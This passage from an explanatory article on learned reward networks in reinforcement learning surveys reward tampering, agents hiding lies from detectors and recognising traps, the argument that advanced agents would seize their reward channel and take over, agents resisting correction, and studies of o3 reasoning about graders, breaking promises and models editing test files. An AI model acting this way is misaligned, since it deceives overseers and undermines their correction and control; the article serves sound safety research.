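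A picture over the lens would also block the agent's view of things it may need to see, such as the woodpile or an approaching wolf. Ring and Orseau note that their goal-seeking agent has to blind itself this way, whereas the agent with a separate reward signal can fake the reward and keep the rest of its observation intact. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the agent has less incentive to tamper when it and the reward function share the same observations. Giving the network its own camera would remove this protection, because the agent could then cover that camera and still see through its own.

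Tampering would not necessarily make the agent passive either. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can delete the agent's code. An agent that already gets the maximum reward from its box can lose it only if something changes or destroys the agent, so under their assumptions it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive.

### Lying and getting caught lying

An agent can also change the network's input by keeping things out of it. Steven Byrnes's *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, discussed earlier, argues that agents would game their rewards. Byrnes's *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) points out that a reward function can penalise only the lies it detects. "Negative reward for lying and stealing" therefore describes the same function as "negative reward for getting caught lying and stealing", although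 the first sounds like a good reward function and the second like a bad one.

Suppose an honest answer earns 0, an undetected lie earns 1 and a detected lie earns −5. If the function detects half of all lies and the agent cannot predict which, lying earns −2 on average, so training discourages it. If the agent can predict which lies will go undetected, it can tell only those and earn 1 each time. Raising the penalty to 500 would not change this, because the agent never incurs it.

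One proposal is to train the reward network on so many labelled examples of lies that it learns to recognise new ones. Byrnes replies that an agent able to deceive people can also deceive a network trained on people's labels, and that such networks often give strange outputs on unfamiliar inputs. Another proposal is to set traps, where the agent appears to be unobserved but isn't. Byrnes expects a capable agent to learn to recognise traps, much as a prisoner punished for failed escapes still wants to leave when the guards are gone. Training might also favour the simpler rule "don't lie" over "don't lie if you might get caught", but game-playing agents already learn rules with exceptions when the exceptions raise their score, such as avoiding the ghosts in *Pac-Man* except when they turn blue.

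Some experimental evidence supports the concern. *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that language models trained with one reinforcement learning method lied in about 85% of their responses when a lie detector caught only about 35% of lies during training. A more sensitive detector reduced this rate.

Byrnes is writing about future agents that get most of their ability from reinforcement learning. The argument about what the reward favours is convincing. Whether such an agent would come to want to deceive people is a separate question, which the next section discusses.

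### Rewarding what the agent believes

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a way to make the delusion box unattractive. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history of observations and actions. Its utility then depends on the state of the world according to that model, and not on the latest observation. For a fire that is either lit or not, this gives:

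utility = P(lit) × u(lit) + P(not lit) × u(not lit)

Let the utility u be 1 for a lit fire and 0 otherwise. If an agent lets its fire go out and hangs up a picture of one, its history includes both events, so a good model might put the chance of a lit fire at 2%. The utility is then 0.02, however realistic the picture is. Hibbard compares this to his wish for his dogs to be well. When he can't see or hear them, he still believes they are resting in the kitchen, and that belief satisfies his wish. Watching a film changes what he sees without changing that belief.

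Including the actions is essential because the model needs them to determine where the picture came from. A reward network that receives only recent images lacks this information once its window no longer covers the moment when the picture was hung. Everitt and colleagues show that a reward based on the full history could avoid input tampering in principle, but they use the construction by Leike and colleagues mentioned earlier, which rewards only behaviour already known to be acceptable and so is of little practical use.

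Hibbard's proposal requires designers to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. They have to describe a fire, for example, in words, images or sounds and rely on a procedure to find the matching part of the model. The agent fails or keeps searching if nothing matches, and pursues the wrong thing if the wrong part matches. The proposal also needs an accurate model, but Hibbard (2013) argues in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that agents with inaccurate models have simpler and more serious problems, just as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair.

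The argument relies on two worked examples, which Hibbard acknowledges do not prove the result for a broad class of agents. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that some utility functions over states directly reward self-delusion. The image on the camera's sensor is part of the world's state, so an agent whose utility function values a flame in that image would still favour the picture.

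Everitt and colleagues describe a version in which the reward function is a network that reads the agent's belief state, the list of numbers that summarises its history. If this network is frozen, its rewards can become wrong when the agent's model changes how it stores beliefs. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the fire is lit and its model stores this as (0.9, 0.1), with the first number for "lit". A reward network that has learned to return the first number gives 0.9. If further training makes the model store the two numbers in the opposite order, the reward falls to 0.1, although neither the fire nor the agent's confidence has changed. Designers would have to freeze the model as well or keep retraining the reward network.

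Even with a frozen model, the reward network might score some beliefs incorrectly, and the agent could then seek them out, as it did the sunset. The belief state must also contain the relevant fact. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to track the real fire only if the fire might affect something the agent later observes, such as its temperature or the view when the picture falls down.

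### Judging plans by the present reward function

Another proposal, which Everitt and colleagues call current-reward-function optimisation, is meant for agents that might alter their reward function. An agent planning at time k scores every imagined future with the reward function it has at time k, even if the plan would change that function. If a plan overwrites the campfire network and leaves the agent in the dark, the new network would output a reward of 100 per step. But the present network scores the dark camp at −1.3, so the plan looks bad.

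A second grid world shows different ways to do this. The reward function initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds, but the user corrects it if the agent passes them. The agent can also change the rewards itself by standing on two squares that switch the reward for each object between −1 and 1. The table gives the best behaviour for five kinds of agent.

| What the agent maximises | Behaviour |
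|---|---|
| Whatever reward it will receive | Sets both rewards to 1, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| Present reward, expecting that a correction would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Present reward, planning as if no correction would change its later actions | Neither avoids the user nor touches the switches, and collects diamonds once corrected |
| The user's intended reward, with corrections as evidence | Goes to the user, then collects diamonds |
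| The reward it would have had under a fixed, harmless policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

The second agent protects its reward function from accidents but also from people who want to fix it. The third accepts corrections because it ignores their effect on its future behaviour. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally produce agents of the third kind, while some variants of SARSA, a related algorithm, may produce agents of the second kind. They also assume that changing the reward function has no direct effect on the world. This assumption could fail if other people could inspect the function, because an agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

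The campfire agent can still hang up a picture, because when it imagines the plan, it passes the imagined images to the present network, which returns 1.2. Michael Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* makes the same objection. Cohen also thinks reward-function tampering is a false problem for an agent that plans with a learned model and already has its reward function as code, because such an agent doesn't need to model the function as something it could change. On that view, nearly all the danger lies in the inputs. Everitt and colleagues recommend combining the third agent's way of planning with rewards based on beliefs. Cohen considers that unworkable in general, because designers would have to supply a perfect model of the world. Everitt and colleagues allow for a learned model, but their reward function still has to interpret it correctly, which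 may be nearly as hard as supplying a perfect one.

### Feedback that the agent cannot influence

The last two agents in the table treat feedback as information about something fixed. The agent that pursues the user's intended reward gains nothing by forging a correction, because a forged correction is no evidence of what the user wants. But to tell good evidence from bad, it needs a rule for how people's feedback depends on their wishes. It can't learn this rule from data, since it never observes the intended reward, so its designers have to write the rule. If they get it wrong, the agent may ignore a genuine correction.

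The other agent uses the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there, so its real actions cannot change that function. This agent doesn't need a written rule about human feedback, but it must predict accurately what would have happened, and it may ignore a correction that people would not have made in that imagined case. Both agents may also seek more information than is good for the user. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates people about their preferences.

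A frozen reward network meets the basic condition in one sense, because the agent cannot affect the feedback that trained it. But the agent can still affect the images the network scores. To handle the picture of the fire correctly, the agent would have to treat the network's score as evidence about the intended reward, and discount that evidence when it has arranged the images itself. A standard agent instead tries to maximise the score.

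### The argument that advanced agents would take control of their reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that the difficulty is built into learning a goal from observations. When designers send a high reward to show that they like something about the world, the agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

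In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the idea with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. Everything the agent has observed fits two hypotheses, that reward equals the number on the box or that it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which supports the second hypothesis. An agent that accepts this hypothesis would try to control what the camera sees.

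The argument has six premises, and each one can fail.

The first assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. Some researchers object that trained agents may do well without pursuing reward (see the next section). Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use its first few attempts at each game to find out what raises the score. The example is persuasive for agents that have to learn new goals as they go, but less so for an agent whose task never changes, such as keeping a campfire burning.

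The second premise is that the agent understands the value of information and will run an experiment when the benefits outweigh the downsides. Cohen does not think this must be true and has designed an exception, a pessimistic agent. But he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do experiment.

The third premise is that the agent does not start with an overwhelming bias against the camera hypothesis. Cohen accepts that a chess program probably would, since "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on planet Earth. But an agent that does useful work in the real world already has to understand cameras and computers, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity. An interviewer suggested covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that if people signal this with a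 button, the agent can adopt the hypothesis that reward equals what the camera sees whenever nobody presses the button. This hypothesis is slightly more complicated, and he would like to see research on whether many such complications could make the agent favor a different one.

This premise matters less when the reward network is frozen. The reward is a function of the camera images, so an agent would be right to believe this. The agent may still fail to learn it, particularly if it never receives an image that conflicts with the state of the fire.

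The fourth premise is that the agent gives up little reward by running the experiment. Suppose honest work earns 0.5 per step, control of the camera would earn 1, and the agent gives the camera hypothesis a 10% chance. If the test takes up one step, the agent loses 0.5 and gains an expected 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for every later step, so the test is worthwhile if more than ten steps remain. An agent that cares only about the next five rewards would not run it. Cohen considers building such short-sighted agents, or agents that no longer learn, a real way to avoid the problem, but expects many developers to want long-term planning and continual learning.

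The fifth is that an agent with enough ways to act could probably secure its reward permanently. Taping paper over the lens would not be enough, because people would notice and switch the agent off. Over a long horizon, even a tiny further reduction in that risk is worth pursuing, so Cohen concludes that the best plan is to take over the world and use all available resources to protect the camera. One way to avoid this, which Cohen has proposed, is to seal the agent and a human operator in a room for each episode, with tripwires that end the episode if anything threatens the seal. Cohen doubts that many developers would go to this trouble without regulation.

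The last premise is that an advanced agent can beat less capable opponents, including people, in a winnable contest. Developers might use other AI systems as guards, but Cohen replies that if these guards also maximise reward, the agent can offer to secure their rewards too, and they would have no reason to refuse. This holds only if the guards also satisfy the earlier premises, so guards with short horizons might refuse.

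In the essay, Cohen gives a 10% chance that every dangerously capable agent built by careless developers would violate at least one premise, and calls this figure optimistic. It is a personal estimate and does not follow from the formal argument.

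## Does the agent come to want what the network rewards?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument concerns an agent that works out where its reward comes from and then tries to secure it. Training on a reward network need not produce such an agent. The policy may never receive the network's scores, and designers can delete the network after training without changing how the agent behaves. High reward therefore shows that the policy acts in ways the network scored highly during training, but not that the policy represents the score or acts to raise it.

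Three campfire agents could earn the same reward in training and still pursue different things:

| Situation | Pursues a burning fire | Pursues the sight of flames | Pursues a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night in training | Tends the fire | Tends the fire | Tends the fire |
| Finds a realistic picture of a fire | Ignores it | Hangs it up | Hangs it up |
| Learns that the network now rewards darkness | Tends the fire | Tends the fire | Puts the fire out |

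The first agent pursues the intended outcome, the second pursues a correlate of it, and the third pursues reward itself. "Pursues" and "wants" are shorthand here. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) treats a system as having a goal if its behaviour amounts to performing some task well, whether or not anything inside it resembles a desire.

### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning will probably not produce reward optimisers. Turner uses this term for agents that reliably prefer getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

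The argument begins with what reward does in a policy-gradient algorithm, the kind that adjusts a policy directly. In its simplest form, the update after an action is:

change in weights = learning rate × reward × gradient of log(probability of the action)

Suppose the campfire agent is equally likely to add a log or wait, and a single weight controls the choice through a logistic function. It adds a log and gets a reward of 1.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update raises its chance of adding a log next time from 50% to 51.5%. The reward is only a multiplier in this update, which works the same way whether or not the policy has any concept of reward.

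Turner next asks what such updates strengthen. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. While doing so, the robot is presumably processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens that processing. Training would strengthen thoughts about the button only if they were already guiding the robot's actions.

Later, the robot may learn that the button changes its future behaviour. Turner argues that it would still have no reason to seize the button, because pressing it would make the robot care about buttons, and then less rubbish would reach the bin. If the robot might hit the button by accident early on, Turner advises keeping it out of reach until the robot can foresee the effect.

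Turner argues that selecting for high reward doesn't necessarily produce agents that pursue reward, because training selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the room, for example, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but most people pursue food, friendship and other things that once accompanied it.

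Theorems guarantee that some algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward, but they assume that the agent explores its options thoroughly. Turner points out that a person who learned this way would travel across the world to take cocaine if the drug were rewarding enough. Real agents don't explore so thoroughly, and one that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

The first step is correct, so the fact that reward trained an agent does not show that the agent must want reward. The claim about which processing gets stronger is a prediction about how networks generalise, and Turner offers no experiments to support it. He also accepts that agents may come to value reward weakly, alongside other things.

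A bad reward network can still produce bad behavior even if the agent never comes to want reward. The CoastRunners boat could circle its lagoon without any notion of points, because training strengthened the circling.

### Agents that do track reward

In 2023, Turner limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which do not learn a model of the environment to plan with. A planner can be built to target reward. For example, a campfire agent that scores its plans with the frozen network will choose the picture over the real fire even if it has never been rewarded for hanging up pictures. A commenter in the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target?* makes the same point about best-of-n sampling, which searches directly for the answer that a reward model scores highest.

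In the same discussion, the writer Gwern argues that even a model-free algorithm can produce a policy that tracks reward. In Gwern's example, an agent chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever. If the rewards are then swapped, it keeps pulling left until further training slowly reverses this. A recurrent network that receives its past rewards as input can learn a policy that switches levers after a few failures, even when its weights are frozen.

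Suppose the good lever, on the left, gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one, on the right, 20%, and the network's memory implies a 2% chance that they have swapped. Each failure on the left multiplies the odds of a swap by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Three failures raise the odds from 1:49 to 64:49, so the right lever becomes the better choice. The training algorithm favoured a policy that behaves as if it calculates these odds, although the algorithm itself never represented them.

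An agent that observes its past reward may still not learn to use it. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training, another player always visited them in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a player that used a wrong order, the agent kept following and received repeated negative rewards, even though its observations included its past reward. Following had always worked in training, so the agent had never needed to use its past reward to decide whether to follow. Gwern's network did learn to use its past reward, because its payoffs kept changing.

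This suggests that reward-tracking is more likely when training covers many tasks with different scoring rules, because working out what the grader checks helps with nearly all of them, while a habit such as putting rubbish in bins helps with only one. Turner acknowledges that a broad curriculum could strengthen such reasoning, though it would also strengthen the rewarded activities themselves.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is a simple goal that needs no extra reasoning. An agent with an unrelated long-term goal would first have to conclude that scoring well now serves that goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) notes that reward-seeking, a mixture of situation-specific habits and an almost arbitrary long-term goal could all produce behaviour that training favours, so researchers cannot tell them apart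 by the reward an agent earns in training.

Language models also weaken one step in Turner's argument. The rubbish robot starts training with no concept of reward, but a language model's pretraining text already covers reward, graders and tests. Reasoning about them can therefore guide the model's actions from the beginning, and training can strengthen that reasoning. The 2022 essay left the effect of pretraining open, and Turner has since accepted this point.

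### A correct reward and the wrong goal

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when every reward it receives is correct. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation if the agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. An agent that gets stuck or acts at random has lost its competence, which is a different and often less harmful failure.

The best-known demonstration is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). It used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. A written rule gave 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

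The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the hazards skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same rewards in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

A later project, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Agents often run into a coin on their path by chance, so the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

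Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But they knew that the coin's position was what they needed to vary. Designers of the campfire agent might move the fire around but always leave it inside the same ring of stones, and the agent could then learn to sit beside the stones.

### When the value function disagrees

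Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's value function, its learned estimate of future reward. They compared the estimates for 950 images from different parts of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

When the researchers made the end wall passable, the value function gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The same training process had thus produced a reward for the coin, a value function that favoured the wall and a policy that went right.

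This matters most for agents that plan. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes explains that such agents generally use the value function, not the reward function, to judge complex plans before carrying them out. Training makes the value function approximate future reward in familiar situations, but an inventive plan leads to unfamiliar ones, where the two can differ.

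Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses to try a highly addictive drug for fear of addiction. The brain's innate reward circuits would respond strongly to the drug, but the person's learned evaluation of the plan to take it is negative, and that evaluation determines what they do. Some people go further and change their own reward. Some people with alcohol addiction, for example, take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant.

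In this example, the disagreement helps the person. For a programmer who wrote the reward function, it means the agent can reject what the programmer chose to reward and even alter the reward function to match its own evaluation.

Suppose the campfire designers have corrected their network so that it gives a low score to pictures of fires. The agent has never encountered such a picture, and its value function predicts a return of 20 for hanging one up. It carries out the plan and gets −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate falls to 20 + 0.1 × (−2 − 20) = 17.8. More attempts would correct it further, but each correction comes after the agent has acted. Byrnes notes that this is too late if the plan was to copy the agent to another computer or edit the reward function.

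Making the value function match the reward function more closely is safe only if the reward is right. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes warns that an agent whose motivations fit a flawed reward function too well will exploit the reward function's errors. Designers could stop updating the value function early, but that would leave its remaining mistakes uncorrected.

### Language models that reason about their graders

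Two recent studies followed OpenAI's reasoning model o3 through reinforcement learning aimed at improving its capabilities, before any safety training. The first, OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), measured how often the model's written reasoning mentioned rewards, grading or oversight from outside the scenario it faced. Such mentions became more common during training, on tests of both ability and alignment.

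On the alignment tests, the model said it might be in such a test in 20.6% of responses, up from 2%, even though it had not trained on those tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the trend, because in a test that tempts the model to falsify records, reasoning about oversight increased while the total length of reasoning stayed about the same.

A model that mentions a grader in its reasoning doesn't necessarily obey it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found high rates of such reasoning alongside both good and bad behaviour. A model can also act on a belief about its grader without writing the belief down. The second study, by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, therefore changed models' beliefs and measured how they acted.

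Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of each model on invented articles, memos and other documents. In one set, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in the programming language Python, and users prefer loops. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. Each belief took about 4,600 documents, which described only what people and graders prefer, never how a model responds. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated:

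grader gap = share of comprehensions if the grader prefers them − share if the grader prefers loops

The gap is positive if a model follows the grader and negative if it follows users. The documents must describe users as having the opposite preference to the grader. Otherwise, a model might assume that users shared the grader's preference and write comprehensions to please them.

To validate the measure, the researchers trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the gaps always correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On the other three tests, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

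The team then tested four checkpoints of o3 on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the grader gap grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Gaps in pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it could not finish the task without that tool. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

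| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it trained on any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. The belief that the grader rewards honesty caused the larger change. It nearly stopped the lying, even though the same documents described leaders who preferred a finished task. The second honesty test, on falsifying records, showed the same pattern.

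These results are good evidence that o3's behaviour came to depend more on its beliefs about the grader. However, they come from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust the documents and training method extensively before the measurements became reliable, and training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways.

The results do not show why the model follows the grader. It might value approval for its own sake or use approval to protect some other goal, and both count as reward-seeking under this measure. A researcher who had studied o3's reasoning commented on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* that the correct interpretation is "we can't tell what it is". Turner's definition is also narrower, since breaking a promise to finish a task is not the same as preferring reward to a finished task.

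### Rules, networks and the spread of cheating

None of this evidence isolates the effect of a learned reward network. The rewards in CoinRun and the coloured-spheres task came from written rules. The grader in the invented documents scores code in training with "verifiable rewards", which usually means rule-based checks such as unit tests. OpenAI calls the o3 run "capabilities-focused", which could mean rules, networks or both. A network's scores could plausibly have the same effect as rewards from written rules, since the update formula uses only the reward's value, not its source.

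The Apollo study also included two models whose rewards certainly came from rules. Redwood Research had trained them on coding tasks with unit tests as the reward, and both learned to cheat by editing the test files. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b had an average grader gap of 86 points on list comprehensions, against 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose from 2 to 15. The invented documents contained nothing about editing tests, so the models had learned something broader than that one way of cheating.

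Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's late-2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, as evidence that training on overt reward hacking can increase misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. Wang, Tian and colleagues suggest that a model which learns shortcuts may come to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and then extend that strategy to deception in other settings.

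Inoculation prompting, one partial remedy, changes the training instructions so that the rewarded behaviour no longer conflicts with what the developers asked for. Højmark and colleagues note that undesirable generalisation can still occur.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of Anthropic's tests on o3 and found no misaligned behaviour. This is consistent with Anthropic's result, because successful reward hacking remained very rare in that part of o3's training. Their finding suggests that a model can reason more and more about its grader without becoming broadly malicious.

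### What a correct reward network would secure

Suppose the campfire designers had a network that gave the intended reward for every history the agent could produce. Training would no longer strengthen sunset-watching or the use of pictures, and a planner that scored its plans with the network would have the right target if it predicted their consequences accurately. The designers could also detect goal misgeneralisation when it occurred, because an agent sitting beside an empty ring of stones would get a low score. An agent that exploits a faulty network, by contrast, gets a high score.

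But a low score doesn't undo what the agent has already done. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left. The reward was correct, and the agent never stopped learning. As it became skilled, it usually cut down every tree, then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees to extinction and could never recover.

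Even a correct network would not guarantee good behaviour when it is not running. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a companion article to the Apollo study, notes that even with a perfect grader, a model could behave differently when nobody grades it or when the grade has no consequences. An agent that pursues the score would tend the fire while it believed the network was running, but might stop once it learned that the designers had switched it off.

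Varied training can distinguish an agent that wants the fire from one that wants the stones, as randomly placed coins did in CoinRun, but it can't distinguish an agent that wants the fire from one that wants the score in this way, because a correct network gives both the same reward in every training situation. To tell those two apart, designers would have to examine how the agent acts when its beliefs about the network change, or examine the policy's internal workings.

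## How can a reward network be checked and its errors limited?

Reward networks are never perfectly correct, so designers need to find errors before training an agent and limit the harm from the errors they miss. They usually start by measuring held-out accuracy. People pick the clip or answer they prefer from each of a set of pairs that the network has not trained on, and the accuracy is the share of pairs in which the network scores their pick higher.

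This check is easy to run, but it doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. A network that gives a roaring fire 0.51, a small fire 0.50 and darkness 0.49 ranks every pair correctly. But under the reweighting formula in the section on optimisation, with β = 0.5, training would raise the probability of the roaring fire relative to darkness by only 4%.

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. Confusing two dark scenes does little harm, but ranking a sunset above a fire can ruin the agent. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes versions of accuracy that account for how much each mistake would harm training. These measures usually predicted a language model's final performance better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

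### How well accuracy predicts behaviour

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured the link in an artificial setting where the intended reward was known. They trained ten reward networks from the same language model and flipped a different share of the labels in each one's training data. Each network in turn then stood in for the intended reward, with the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they calculated:

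share of gain kept = gain from optimising the copy / gain from optimising the intended reward

Both gains are measured in the intended reward. If optimising that reward directly raises it from 1 to 3, and optimising the copy raises it from 1 to 2, the share is 0.5.

The rank correlation between a copy's accuracy and its result was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Accuracy therefore helps predict the result, but copies with similar accuracy often led to quite different ones. The simulated errors were random label flips, whereas people make systematic mistakes, so accuracy may be a weaker predictor in practice.

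The most informative test pairs depended on how hard the policy was optimised. They paired a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good answer with a middling one for PPO, probably because PPO moves the policy further towards the top of the quality range. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy can mislead if the test answers differ from those the policy gives during training. One remedy is to test on answers from the model that will be trained. When Wen and colleagues tried this, the correlation rose slightly for PPO, to 0.65, but fell to 0.64 for best-of-n.

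In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured overoptimisation in 14 existing reward networks for mathematics, where the correctness of an answer can serve as the intended reward. They drew up to 1,024 answers per problem, plotted the network's score and the true result against the number of answers drawn, and divided the area between the two curves by the area under the true one. This direct measurement took more than 500,000 model runs per network, so they looked for tests that could predict overoptimisation with less computation. The table shows four of their 16 test designs, with r², the share of the variation in overoptimisation that each test accounts for.

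| Correct answer | Wrong answers | r² |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | One, from a version of GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 |
| The same solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one GPT-4o answer in different styles | 0.21 |
| The same solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| The same solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

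For mathematics, RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, compared correct solutions written by people with incorrect ones written by machines. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a network could do well by preferring short answers. Accuracy on a benchmark is a much better predictor of how well a network will work in practice when the right and wrong answers look alike and the wrong ones come from many sources.

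Fitting a test too closely to overoptimisation can also make it worse at predicting other results. Some of the designs that predicted overoptimisation best, with an r² around 0.9, predicted PPO results less well than a design with a looser fit (0.74 against 0.83). These differences are uncertain because they come from only 14 networks.

In robotics, Lee and colleagues found the strong correlation of 0.83 mentioned earlier. But they mostly compared checkpoints of one network at different stages of its training, and choosing between several finished networks is probably harder. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculated how much such a choice can lose in the worst case. With K candidates, a correlation r guarantees nothing at all unless:

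1 − r² < 2.92 / K

At r = 0.9, the guarantee disappears once there are fifteen candidates. A newer benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (2025), reports a correlation of 0.87 over 113 reward models, and Viola calculates that the guarantee requires at least 0.987 for that many. The benchmark can still be useful, because the guarantee covers the worst case and not the typical one. *RewardBench 2* describes accuracy as necessary but not sufficient, and advises developers to reuse the best network's recipe in their own set-up instead of simply taking the network.

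### Distances between reward functions

A distance between two reward functions estimates how differently an agent would behave under each, without training the agent. Subtracting the functions' outputs does not work, because doubling every reward changes the outputs a lot without changing the best policy, and 0.001R and −0.001R are almost equal but favour opposite behaviour.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that avoids both problems. It first removes potential-based shaping by converting each reward R into a standard form:

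C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn at random. Suppose two places are equally likely, a camp with a potential of 2 and a woodpile with a potential of 5, and γ is 0.9. For a walk from the camp to the woodpile, shaping adds 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 to the reward. It also changes the three averaged terms by −1.665, −1.15 and +0.315. These four changes sum to zero, so the shaped reward has the same standard form as the original.

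The second step calculates the correlation between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions:

distance = √((1 − correlation) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for opposite ones and 0.22 for a correlation of 0.9. Doubling a reward does not change the distance, because correlation does not depend on scale. Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small enough distance limits the regret of the best policy, even in an environment with different dynamics, as long as the chosen transitions cover those the policy produces.

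One test of EPIC used a simulated maze where an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward, measured on transitions from three sources, and the return under the true reward of new agents trained on it.

| Reward | Random behaviour | Expert behaviour | Mixture | Return | Return with the wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
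| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, using states | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, using states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance correctly identified the two adversarial rewards as bad. The agents that had trained alongside them did well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, so judging the rewards by those returns would have missed the problem. The last reward was designed to fool the method. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random behaviour rarely reaches that spot and experts almost never do, so the distance computed from their transitions made the reward look excellent. The distance revealed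 the fault only with transitions from the mixture, which gets past the wall and then strays.

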